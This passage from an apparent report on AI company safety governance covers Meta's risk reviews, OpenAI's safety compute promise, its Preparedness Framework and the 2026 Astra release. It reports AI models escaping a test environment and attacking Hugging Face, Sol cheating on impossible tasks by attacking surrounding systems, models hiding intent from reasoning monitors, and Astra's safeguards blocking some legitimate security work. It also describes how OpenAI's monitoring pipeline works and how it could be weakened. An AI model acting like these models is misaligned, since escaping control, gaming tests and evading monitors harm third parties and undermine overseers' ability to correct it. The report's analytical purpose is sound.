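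Under the new system, a product team fills in a questionnaire and receives an "instant decision" that lists the risks and the requirements it must meet before launch, TipRanks reported, citing NPR. According to Engadget's *Meta will reportedly soon use AI for most product risk assessments*, Meta was considering automated reviews even for risks to young people and for violent content, and current and former employees warned that AI might miss serious problems.

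Meta disputed this picture, saying that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still deal with new and complex issues. The Decoder's *Meta plans to automate 90% of its internal risk and data protection checks* reported that products in the European Union would keep a separate review process. IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, reported that Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, complained of "unfortunate mischaracterizations" and insisted that "AI is not making risk decisions". When software applies rules written by people, those people still make the general decision, but a particular product may reach users without anyone having looked at it.

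Automation could still improve the reviews. Suppose a company makes 10,000 product changes a year, 100 of them dangerous, and sends 90% of all changes to an automated system. Its reviewers then read 1,000 cases instead of 10,000, and can examine each one more closely. If the questionnaire correctly sends 95 of the dangerous changes to a person, only five depend on the automated check. But if product teams describe half of the dangerous changes as routine, 50 will go through without human review. The result depends much more on how well the questionnaire sorts cases than on the share of reviews automated.

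The people who fill in the questionnaire have a reason to make a product sound routine, and may not recognise a risk. Zvika Krieger, who was Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that the company does not mainly judge them on privacy. He said self-assessments had sometimes turned into box-ticking that missed significant risks. Meta could check for missed risks by having people review a random sample of the "low-risk" cases and publishing how many they would have classified differently.

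In October 2025 Meta told staff in its risk organisation that it was cutting jobs there because automation had replaced much of the manual work, Business Insider reported. The cuts made the questionnaire more important, since fewer people remained to catch its mistakes.

### The chatbot standards

In August 2025 the Reuters journalist Jeff Horwitz reported in *Meta's AI rules have let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids, offer false medical info* that he had obtained Meta's internal chatbot standards. The document, more than 200 pages long, set out what chatbot behaviour staff and contractors should treat as acceptable. It allowed a chatbot to engage a child in "romantic or sensual" conversation and to help a user argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people.

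According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the standards. A tester who followed them would have passed a chatbot that flirted with a child.

Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, but said that the examples about children were erroneous and inconsistent with its policies, and that it had removed them after Reuters asked about them. The standards also prohibited describing children under 13 as sexually desirable, so somebody had thought about where to draw the line, which makes a simple drafting mistake harder to believe. Some of the people who approved the document might still not have read the passage, because the document was so long, just as QinetiQ approved the Nimrod safety case without reading the reports.

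More signatures would not necessarily have helped, because everyone who signed worked for Meta and reviewed the same text. An outside specialist in child protection would probably have objected to the passage immediately. Publishing the standards would have had a similar effect, since Meta withdrew the passage as soon as a journalist asked about it.

Some of Meta's safety staff objected to romantic chatbots for young users, according to internal documents that New Mexico's attorney general filed in a lawsuit and Reuters reported in January 2026. The state alleged that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, still approved minors' access to the chatbots and opposed stricter controls. Meta replied that the state had selected documents to give a misleading picture. The state does have an incentive to choose the most damaging messages, but if its account is accurate, the final decision was Zuckerberg's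 alone and the safety staff could only advise. That month Meta announced that it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters while it developed a new version with parental controls.

### The delay to Muse

By contrast, Zuckerberg wrote in September 2026 that Meta had delayed Muse by several months to work on safety and security (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). Muse is a family of Meta's AI models, and Infobae (2026) describes the delayed product as a personal AI agent, a system that carries out tasks for its user.

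A delay of several months would be expensive in such a competitive market, so if safety was the reason, it outweighed strong commercial pressure. But the only evidence for that reason is Zuckerberg's word. He did not identify a test that Muse had failed, a safeguard that Meta had added or a reviewer who had asked for more time. He also had a reason to emphasise the delay, because the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had just called for the industry to slow down and he was arguing that each company could manage its own pace.

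Zuckerberg thought companies already had enough incentive to be careful, because people would reject agents that did not do what they asked and harmful models could lead to large legal claims. Those incentives are strongest for harms that customers notice or courts can trace to the company. They gave Meta less reason to worry about its chatbot standards while those standards were secret.

### Reviewers without a veto

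Researchers have interviewed people who do this kind of work, usually without naming their employers. Bogdana Rakova and three colleagues spoke to 26 practitioners at 19 organisations for *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2021). The practitioners often said the work began only after outside pressure, such as bad publicity. Much of it depended on individuals who did it on top of their normal jobs, and performance reviews seldom rewarded them. The practitioners wanted companies to build the checks into ordinary product development and to judge staff partly on the results.

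Sanna Ali and colleagues interviewed 25 people who worked on AI ethics in technology companies. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics in Technology Companies* (2023) describes companies whose policies, practices and outcomes had become decoupled, in Meyer and Rowan's sense. The interviewees struggled to get attention in organisations built around product launches, and ethical improvements were hard to express in the numbers managers used to set goals. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships they needed to get anything done. The cuts at Microsoft must have had the same effect on people who had worked with its Ethics and Society team.

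Ali and colleagues called these workers "ethics entrepreneurs", because they had to win support for their work instead of relying on formal authority. They took a personal risk when they raised a problem close to a launch, especially if they came from a marginalised group. They had no veto that would have made objecting part of their job, so an objection could look like one employee's attempt to delay everyone else.

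Engineers often lack this power too. David Widder and colleagues surveyed 115 software engineers and interviewed 21 for *It's about power* (2023). The engineers' concerns ranged from simple bugs to the purpose of their whole industry. Many had recognised an ethical problem but could not resolve it, because of their employer's incentives or because they could not afford to lose their job. Widder and colleagues concluded that engineers need the collective power to act on ethical problems, not just training to spot them.

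None of these studies can show how common the problem is. People who are frustrated with their employer may be more willing to talk to a researcher, and a reviewer may never learn that a product team dropped an idea because it expected an objection. Most of the interviews also took place before companies began racing to release chatbots, which may have strengthened or weakened reviewers' position. But the three studies covered different groups of people and found similar obstacles, so it is unlikely that one badly run company explains the findings.

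Reviewers without a veto can still get changes made, mainly by asking for changes that are easier for the product team to accept. Adding a confirmation step, tightening a filter or making the first release smaller is much easier to accept than cancelling the launch, and most of the changes in Microsoft's report are of this kind. Reviewers can also present the problem as a defect that will annoy customers, or point to a law that the product might break. These methods work best when safety and commercial interests overlap, and are much less useful when customers want the dangerous feature, as with a companion chatbot that flirts with its users.

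A senior ally can make up for some of the missing authority. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company that Altman had falsely told her its lawyers had decided a new model did not need to go to the Deployment Safety Board, according to AI Directory. She contacted Jason Kwon, then OpenAI's general counsel, and made sure the board reviewed the model anyway, TokenFeed reported. This is her side of a dispute, and both reports are second-hand. If her account is right, the model was reviewed because she checked what the chief executive had told her and was senior enough to act on what she learned.

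## OpenAI's safety teams and the computing power promised to them

A safety team studying advanced AI also needs resources, mainly compute, which is time on the specialised chips that train and run models. Product teams want the same chips, so a company cannot use the chip time it gives to safety research for its products.

In July 2023 OpenAI publicly promised a large amount of compute to a new team called Superalignment. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. Alignment is the work of making AI systems behave as people intend. The team had four years to work out how to do this for systems much more intelligent than humans, but OpenAI disbanded it after ten months.

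### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI promised computing power for alignment twice in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), in different words. At the top, it said it was starting a new team and dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it said the compute would go to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment" over the next four years. It called the new team its "chief basic research bet" but expected many other teams to contribute. Most readers of the first version would think the compute was for the Superalignment team, while the second version lets OpenAI give some of it to other teams.

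Both versions cover only the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. A reader of the South China Morning Post could have taken the promise to mean a fifth of all the compute OpenAI would secure over the next four years, which would be far more.

The team's research plan depended on compute because the team intended to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, and then run that system on a vast scale. Leike wrote at the time that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

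### What the team received

The main account of what happened next is Fortune's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), which drew on about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work. They said OpenAI never set the promised compute aside and instead gave Superalignment a much smaller share of its ordinary compute budget, which it reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute between budget meetings, but executives routinely refused the team's requests, even though its total compute never came close to the promised 20%.

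Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals. Mira Murati was among those who made the decisions. By her own account, she had insisted on a safety board review of a new model.

Leike resigned in May 2024, two days after OpenAI announced Sutskever's departure. He wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and sometimes "struggling for compute", and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then reassigned the remaining staff, about 25 people, to other teams.

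Leike's public statement supports the anonymous accounts, though some of Kahn's sources may have been his colleagues and shared his grievances. Most of the sources said the team's troubles got worse after Altman's brief dismissal in November 2023, which Sutskever had voted for, but one said the team had been short of compute from the start. The sources said Sutskever was the only member with enough influence to win compute for the team, and he never came back to work after Altman's return. If the sources are right, the public promise gave the team little protection once its most powerful member had lost his position.

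OpenAI did not respond to Kahn, but Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied to Leike on X. They thanked him and wrote that OpenAI had to keep "elevating our safety work to match the stakes of each new model". They put more weight on testing models in development than on theoretical methods for controlling future ones. That is a reasonable position on safety research, but it does not explain why the team did not get the compute it was promised.

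Executives may have had good reasons for some of the refusals, such as thinking that an experiment was badly designed or that another team could learn more from the same chips. But a team with a guaranteed share of computing power should not have to justify its requests every quarter. Superalignment published experiments in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source told Kahn that the shortage had held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

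### How much compute 20% could mean

The same source said OpenAI never explained how it would calculate the 20%. The figure might have meant 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% a year at first, with most of the compute in the final year.

An invented example shows how much these readings differ. An imagined company has secured 100 units of compute when it makes the promise. It then uses 100 units in the first year, 300 in the second, 900 in the third and 2,700 in the fourth. The table shows how many units the safety researchers get under each reading, with their share of that year's compute in brackets.

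| Reading of the promise | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 units, spread evenly | 5 (5%) | 5 (1.7%) | 5 (0.6%) | 5 (0.2%) | 20 |
| 20 units, mostly in the last year | 1 (1%) | 1 (0.3%) | 1 (0.1%) | 17 (0.6%) | 20 |
| 20 units every year | 20 (20%) | 20 (6.7%) | 20 (2.2%) | 20 (0.7%) | 80 |
| 20% of each year's compute | 20 (20%) | 60 (20%) | 180 (20%) | 540 (20%) | 800 |

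Depending on how the promise is read, the company could owe its researchers 20 units of compute or 800. OpenAI limited the promise to compute "secured to date", which rules out the 800, but many people probably thought it had promised something close to that figure. Under any other reading, the researchers get less than 1% of the company's compute by the fourth year.

OpenAI's actual compute has also grown fast. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*, citing The Information, reports that the cost of running OpenAI's models quadrupled in 2025. Some of the increase came from buying expensive capacity at short notice, so the amount of compute probably grew less than fourfold.

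A fixed amount of compute can still be a sensible promise. OpenAI could not know in 2023 how much compute it would have in 2027, and 20 units might be plenty for 25 researchers in the first year. But the same 20 units would allow fewer experiments on the newest models each year, because those experiments usually need more compute as the models grow.

The four years run until July 2027. The promise set no yearly amounts, so OpenAI could give very little for three years and still say it intended to keep it. A large allocation in the last year would have been useless to the Superalignment team, which no longer existed by then.

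In 2024 five US senators asked OpenAI what steps it was taking to keep its promise to dedicate 20% of its computing resources to safety research or, if it was not doing so, what percentage it did dedicate, in a letter published by the Office of Senator Brian Schatz. BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company would continue to uphold the promise over multiple years. The senators had asked for the actual percentage only if OpenAI was not dedicating 20%, so Kwon could answer their question without giving one.

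In a post on 1 August 2024, which NDTV reproduced, Altman restated the promise as at least 20% of "the computing resources" for "safety efforts across the entire company". He dropped the words "secured to date", which made the promise sound larger, but he also widened its purpose from superintelligence alignment to safety efforts in general, which made it much easier to keep. In 2023 OpenAI had described Superalignment's work as additional to its existing work on the safety of products such as ChatGPT. If that existing work counts towards the 20%, OpenAI can meet part of the promise with compute it would have used anyway.

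OpenAI can reasonably argue that it never reserved all the promised compute for one team, since its 2023 announcement mentioned many teams. It could have avoided most of the dispute by publishing how much compute the team would get each quarter and letting the team's leaders use it without asking again. The Columbia accident investigators similarly recommended that NASA headquarters, not the shuttle programme, pay for independent safety engineers.

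### The teams after Superalignment

OpenAI also closed its AGI Readiness team in 2024. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a single system about as capable as a person. Rosie Campbell, a former team member, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit that OpenAI was very research-focused when she joined in 2021 but became "more like a product-focused organization", according to NeuronFeed.

*Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported Daniel Kokotajlo's own estimate that nearly half of the OpenAI staff who had worked on the long-term risks of AI had left within several months.

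OpenAI still had its Preparedness team, which assessed whether its models could cause a catastrophe and designed ways to contain them. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, weeks after OpenAI's models escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) summarises the report. Senior staff in existing teams took over the work, with separate people responsible for biological and cyber risks. Dylan Scandinaro, who had run Preparedness since February, moved to work on AI that improves itself. OpenAI also merged its safety organisation back into research in July, and its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left at the same time.

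OpenAI disputed the Financial Times story, but the newspaper did not withdraw it. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told The Next Web, which admitted that it should have asked for comment before publishing. The spokesperson said that research leads for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the new head of safety.

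Both sides agree that OpenAI has divided the work by subject among senior people, but they disagree about whether those people still form a team. Having the same manager, Jain, does not settle that. It would help to know whether she controls their staff and compute, and whether she can hold back a model when one of them finds a problem, but OpenAI's statement covers only who they report to.

### One safety team or several

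The Next Web's main worry was that no single team now looks at all the risks together, which matters because dangerous abilities can combine. A cyber specialist might find that a model is fairly good at attacking computers, while a colleague might find it fairly good at working for days without supervision. Neither result may look alarming until somebody considers both. A central team also gives regulators, journalists and OpenAI's own staff somebody to hold responsible for a decision, and it is under less pressure from any one product's deadline.

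One argument for spreading safety work across product teams is that a central team can be far from the models it assesses, and it hears about designs later than reviewers inside the product teams do. The Next Web acknowledged that a central team can become the place where warnings "go to be filed". CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* reports that Brockman defended the reorganisation in these terms, saying it would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development".

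Brockman gave an example of the benefits in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. OpenAI had moved 25% of its production engineers to securing its own systems, and he said the change required teams to work together "very tightly in a loop". A separate safety team would struggle to get a quarter of another department's engineers just by asking. But OpenAI had just suffered a very public security failure, which gave every team a reason to cooperate. Teams may have no such reason to cooperate on research into a danger that is still years away.

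Superalignment's history gives some support to both arguments. No product depended on the team's research, so OpenAI could refuse its requests without delaying a product. Closer ties to the product teams might have given it more leverage, but those teams would have had little reason to spend their own compute on controlling systems that did not exist yet. Long-term research therefore probably needs a budget outside product managers' control. By contrast, people who test a model shortly before release need to know it well, so it makes sense for them to work beside its developers, as long as somebody else judges the results.

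### Monitoring as a running cost

In August 2026 OpenAI committed compute to safety in another way, by tying it to the work that creates the risk. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that after the Hugging Face attack the company began to require automated monitoring of much of its own training and testing. It had previously concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that nobody had been monitoring the model that escaped.

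In the first stage of monitoring, simple detectors check the model's internal activity as it produces each token, or small piece of text. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated systems, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning for signs of problems such as data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

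The rule applies whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools during evaluations or reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error. It also covers all tool use by Astra, which was unreleased at the time.

OpenAI estimated that the monitoring uses extra compute equal to "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored". Inference means running a model rather than training it. The figure is not a share of OpenAI's total compute, although Constantin called it "a fifth of the machine, spent watching the machine". If a company uses 1,000 units of compute a month and monitors 200 units of inference, the monitoring adds 40 units, which raises its total use by 4%. If it monitored 800 units, the increase would be 16%. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, OpenAI did not disclose how much of its compute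 it monitors, and the percentage varies considerably from one kind of work to another.

The 20% for monitoring is therefore very different from the 20% promised in 2023. The compute for monitoring grows with the work it covers. If OpenAI triples its monitored inference, the monitoring should need about three times as much compute, whereas the amount promised in 2023 stayed the same however large the company became. Nobody has to request the monitoring compute every quarter either, because a research team that wants to train a powerful model with tools has to run the monitoring too. An executive who wants to save that compute must change the rule or make an exception to it, which is much easier to notice than a refused request from Superalignment.

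OpenAI also said it was moving safety and alignment work into the more secure computing environments it now required first, while a significant number of other workloads remained paused. According to Kahn, safety researchers were left waiting for compute in 2024.

Monitoring can catch a model that is misbehaving now, but it does not replace the research OpenAI promised in 2023, when Superalignment set out to learn how to control much more capable future systems. OpenAI might still count monitoring towards its 20%, since Altman's 2024 version of the commitment covered safety efforts across the company. Even in the 2023 announcement, OpenAI expected contributions "from developing new methods to scaling them up to deployment". Brockman told Stratechery that "so much of the compute goes into safety and alignment", but he did not give a figure or explain what he included.

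OpenAI wrote the monitoring rule itself and can weaken it. A team in a hurry could argue that its model is less capable than Sol, or that a test does not involve tools. Engineers could also make the detectors cheaper and less sensitive while the rule still appeared to be in force. Even good detectors have limits, as OpenAI found earlier. The Next Web quotes its finding that monitoring a model's reasoning "does not eliminate all misbehavior and can cause a model to hide its intent". To show how well the system works, OpenAI would have to publish how many planted violations the monitoring catches in tests and how often its staff have paused a run because of an alert, since the system's cost does not measure its effectiveness.

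## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and the decision to release a model

A safety team with enough compute can find out what a model can do, but it may have no say in whether the company releases it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains the company's rules for that decision. OpenAI published the first version in December 2023 and the second on 15 April 2025. The framework covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

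In 2026 OpenAI had to apply these rules to GPT-6 Astra, a model at the highest danger level, and released it with restrictions. A few weeks later it held back a newer version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of how the model behaved in tests.

### Who decides

Before a release, OpenAI's staff run automated tests as proxies for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computers. For each test, OpenAI sets a score in advance that suggests the model may have reached a capability threshold. The staff send the results in a Capabilities Report to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of leaders from several parts of the company. The group can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for deeper tests, such as attacks by human experts or trials in a biology laboratory.

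If the model has crossed a threshold, the staff also write a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the safeguard against each one, the evidence that the safeguard works, and the residual risk. The group can then recommend a release, a more limited release, or stronger safeguards, or it can ask for more evidence.

The final decision belongs to "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. That person accepts or refuses the residual risk, appoints the advisory group's members for one-year terms, chooses its chair and decides how much to spend on safeguards. Leadership can also decide without the group, which OpenAI says cannot "filibuster". OpenAI expects the group to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

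The advisory group therefore has about as much formal power as Lehman's risk officer, who could object to a higher risk limit but not prevent it. The chief executive is responsible for both revenue and safety, a combination that the Columbia investigators wanted to end in the shuttle programme. But the arrangement has the advantage of making one person answerable for the decision, unlike the three-way approval of the Nimrod safety case. It also prevents a committee from blocking a release indefinitely by asking for one more test.

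OpenAI promises to record the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of the group's recommendation. Some of the staff could therefore find out if the chief executive overruled the group. But the recommendation is not among the things OpenAI promises to publish about a major release.

The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees leadership. It can review decisions and require reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. Leadership can release a model without the committee's approval, so the committee has to learn of a problem early enough to act on it.

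### The committee's power to halt a release

The Safety and Security Committee gained more authority in October 2025. OpenAI, which began as a non-profit, had to agree the terms of a corporate restructuring with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Under those terms, the committee has the power to halt releases. The California Attorney General's Office said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that it had secured concessions to ensure that OpenAI would use charitable assets for their intended purpose and prioritise safety.

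The April 2025 framework had given the board the power to reverse a decision, but OpenAI can rewrite its framework whenever it likes. A promise to two state attorneys general would be much harder to withdraw. The committee's members are also somewhat independent of the business, because they sit on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chaired the committee when OpenAI agreed to the terms.

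In its announcements about Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI has not credited the committee with any halt or delay. The committee may still have influenced decisions about both, since executives who know it can stop a release may fix problems in advance. As with Microsoft's reviews, outsiders could judge the committee's influence better if OpenAI published how many releases it had delayed or made conditional.

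A power over releases also does not cover what happens before a release. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 during an internal test. In November, Rob Bonta, the attorney general who had welcomed the concessions, sued OpenAI over the attack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names both the company and the OpenAI Foundation as defendants. The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices. An OpenAI spokesman replied that the state was singling the company out over a challenge that every major AI developer had identified. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

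### High and Critical

OpenAI tracks three kinds of dangerous ability and sets two thresholds for each, High and Critical. A model at the High threshold significantly increases an existing danger, while one at the Critical threshold creates a new kind of danger.

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process of making a biological threat without human help |
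| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting flaws that matter in real operations | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running |

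Once a model reaches the High level, OpenAI must protect it from theft and misuse by insiders or intruders while it is still in development. If the model is at High in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, OpenAI must also have safeguards against misuse before releasing it outside the company. A model at High in cybersecurity also needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour before OpenAI's staff use it on a large scale.

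The rule is stricter at the Critical level, because a model that can break out of its test environment may do damage long before anyone releases it. OpenAI must halt further development until it has "specified safeguards and security controls" that would meet a Critical standard. Read literally, this rule would let the company resume development after only writing the safeguards down. Another part of the framework closes most of this gap by requiring safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development, so OpenAI must also meet the standard.

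But the framework does not set a standard for Critical models. Its lists of possible safeguards and required security controls are for High models, and it does not quantify "sufficiently". OpenAI had no Critical models in April 2025 and said it expected to update the framework before it had one. Postponing the standard was reasonable while the problem was distant, provided OpenAI made the update in time.

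### If a rival releases first

The 2025 version also allows OpenAI to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

Suppose OpenAI has a model with High biological abilities and safeguards that block 95% of dangerous requests, and a rival releases an equally capable model that blocks only 50%. OpenAI could lower its own figure to 70% and still be more protective than the rival. If the rival blocked nothing, almost any safeguard would be more protective, and only the judgement about overall risk would limit how far OpenAI could relax its own. Relaxing safeguards is easiest to justify once a dangerous model is already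 available, because OpenAI, like every other developer, could reason that attackers can use the rival's model anyway.

OpenAI defends the clause by arguing that safeguards on one company's model achieve less once people can get the same ability elsewhere. Strict limits might then mainly inconvenience legitimate users, including those who defend against attacks. The clause at least requires OpenAI to announce the change, whereas Lehman made no announcement when it stopped enforcing its limit on single deals. But the clause makes competition an accepted reason to weaken the policy, even though competition is one of the pressures a binding policy has to withstand.

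OpenAI can also take rivals into account without having to announce it publicly. When the advisory group judges whether safeguards are good enough, it considers the baseline risk from other companies' models as one factor. OpenAI did not announce any adjustment under the clause when it released Astra.

### A week of testing for GPT-4o

In OpenAI's early releases, a weaker part of the process was the time available to find out what a model can do. In 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had fitted its safety tests for GPT-4o, which it launched that May, into a single week. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some testers had only days to assess new models, compared with months previously.

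OpenAI describes a much longer effort in its entry in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, a scheme in which AI developers describe their own practices. The company says that more than 100 outside testers from 29 countries worked on GPT-4o and had access to versions of the model for several months before the launch.

Both accounts can be true, since outside testers may have spent months on unfinished versions while OpenAI's own staff had a week for the formal tests near the end. But early testing only partly makes up for a short final test, because further training can give a model abilities that earlier versions lacked.

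The 2025 framework sets no minimum time for testing, so OpenAI did not break it by testing quickly. The framework relies on automated tests so that OpenAI can keep up with more frequent releases, and a good automated test can find in an hour what took an expert a week. However, OpenAI treats any single round of tests as a lower bound on a model's abilities, because users later find better ways to elicit those abilities. Less time for testing makes OpenAI more likely to place a model below a threshold that the model has crossed, in which case none of the framework's requirements for that threshold apply.

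### The argument that OpenAI had already crossed the line

By July 2026 OpenAI had treated several models as High in cybersecurity but none as Critical. Then GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. They used a zero-day, a flaw unknown to those responsible for the software. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* (Nolan, 2026) quoted several people who thought the incident met the Critical definition.

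Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, asked whether OpenAI disputed the designation and whether it planned to have Critical safeguards before going further. The founder of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, pointed out that the models had worked alone over a weekend, tried different attacks and combined several zero-days. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if this did not count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked.

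OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the threshold. A spokesperson called the incident unprecedented and said OpenAI was reviewing it with outside advisers, under the Safety and Security Committee's oversight, and would publish a technical report. On 7 August OpenAI said it had assessed Sol at High. On 1 September it called Astra, which had not taken part in the attack, the first model it was designating Critical. This implies that OpenAI did not think the unreleased July model had reached the threshold either, but OpenAI did not explain why in the announcement.

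The framework's wording lets OpenAI argue that its models did not reach the Critical threshold. One route to Critical requires zero-day attacks "of all severity levels" in "many" well-defended systems, and the attack involved only a few systems. The Midas Project's founder accepted that the threshold might require a more serious kind of flaw, such as one that gives control of a computer's operating system. The other route is harder to dismiss because it requires a model to devise a new strategy against a well-defended target when given a general goal, and the models had chosen both the target and the method while trying to do well on a test. OpenAI could reply that Hugging Face was not a hardened target or that the methods were not new, but others could assess that argument only if OpenAI made it in public.

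OpenAI and its critics had already disagreed about what the High threshold required. In February, critics said OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity, without the required safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour. OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and that Codex had not shown this ability.

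The framework's table supports the critics more than OpenAI. OpenAI's condition about long independent work appears in the column that describes the risk. The column of required safeguards doesn't include that condition and calls for protection against misalignment before large-scale internal use. OpenAI's reading has some logic, since it makes sense to match a safeguard to the risk it addresses. But the company wrote the rule, interpreted it and benefited from the narrower interpretation, and no outside body had the authority to settle the question.

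### The release of GPT-6 Astra

After several days of tests on the model Astra, OpenAI concluded on the night of 6 August 2026 that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published the next day, announced stricter security. The company also began to monitor all of Astra's work as an agent and paused internal activities with Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements.

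On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the designation and gave some of the evidence. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark that tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did far better than Sol on this test, and discovered and used two zero-days while doing it. In tests led by experts, Astra took over a computer through a web browser when the browser opened a single file. It also found flaws in a well-defended operating system that gave an ordinary user full control.

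OpenAI released the model two days later. The public version refuses many cyber requests, and at first only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work. OpenAI planned to extend that access through Daybreak Blue, a programme for defenders. It admitted that the limits would also prevent some legitimate work by organisations trying to fix their own weaknesses (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026). The safeguards can also interrupt users who have nothing to do with security. If the monitoring system stops a task in ChatGPT, it may ask the user to review the action. For customers who connect their own software to the model, the task ends.

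The rule for Critical models appears to require OpenAI to halt all development, but the company did not do this with Astra in August. It paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls and restarted its largest run on 28 August. OpenAI could argue that the rule did not apply until it confirmed the designation on 1 September, and that it had stronger controls in place by then. But its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document for California and EU law published in May 2026, says the company has taken the more cautious approach of treating models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out.

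A second defence is that OpenAI specified a Critical standard on 7 August, when it listed the new controls, and paused only the work that fell short of it. But on 18 August OpenAI was still describing security requirements that it had defined over the preceding weeks and begun to put in place, while some work on Astra continued. It had expected to update the framework first but had not done so. Outsiders cannot check whether Astra met the standard for a Critical model, because OpenAI has described the safeguards but has not published the criteria for deciding whether they are sufficient.

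Tests of jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules, show why a pass mark matters. On OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, a large improvement on Sol's 59%. But if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would have about a 59% chance of getting past the model at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and the attacker would also have to get past separate filters and avoid account checks. OpenAI may well be right that these layers together are enough, but nobody outside the company can tell what figure would have led it to delay the release.

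OpenAI also tested whether Astra would repeat the behaviour behind the July attack. It gave Astra and Sol very hard or impossible tasks and left a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Without its normal safeguards, Sol tried to cheat this way in 56% of tests and Astra never did. A model might behave better in a test modelled on a famous incident than in an unfamiliar situation. However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that Astra triggered about half as many warnings of serious misbehaviour as Sol in a broader simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks by the company's staff.

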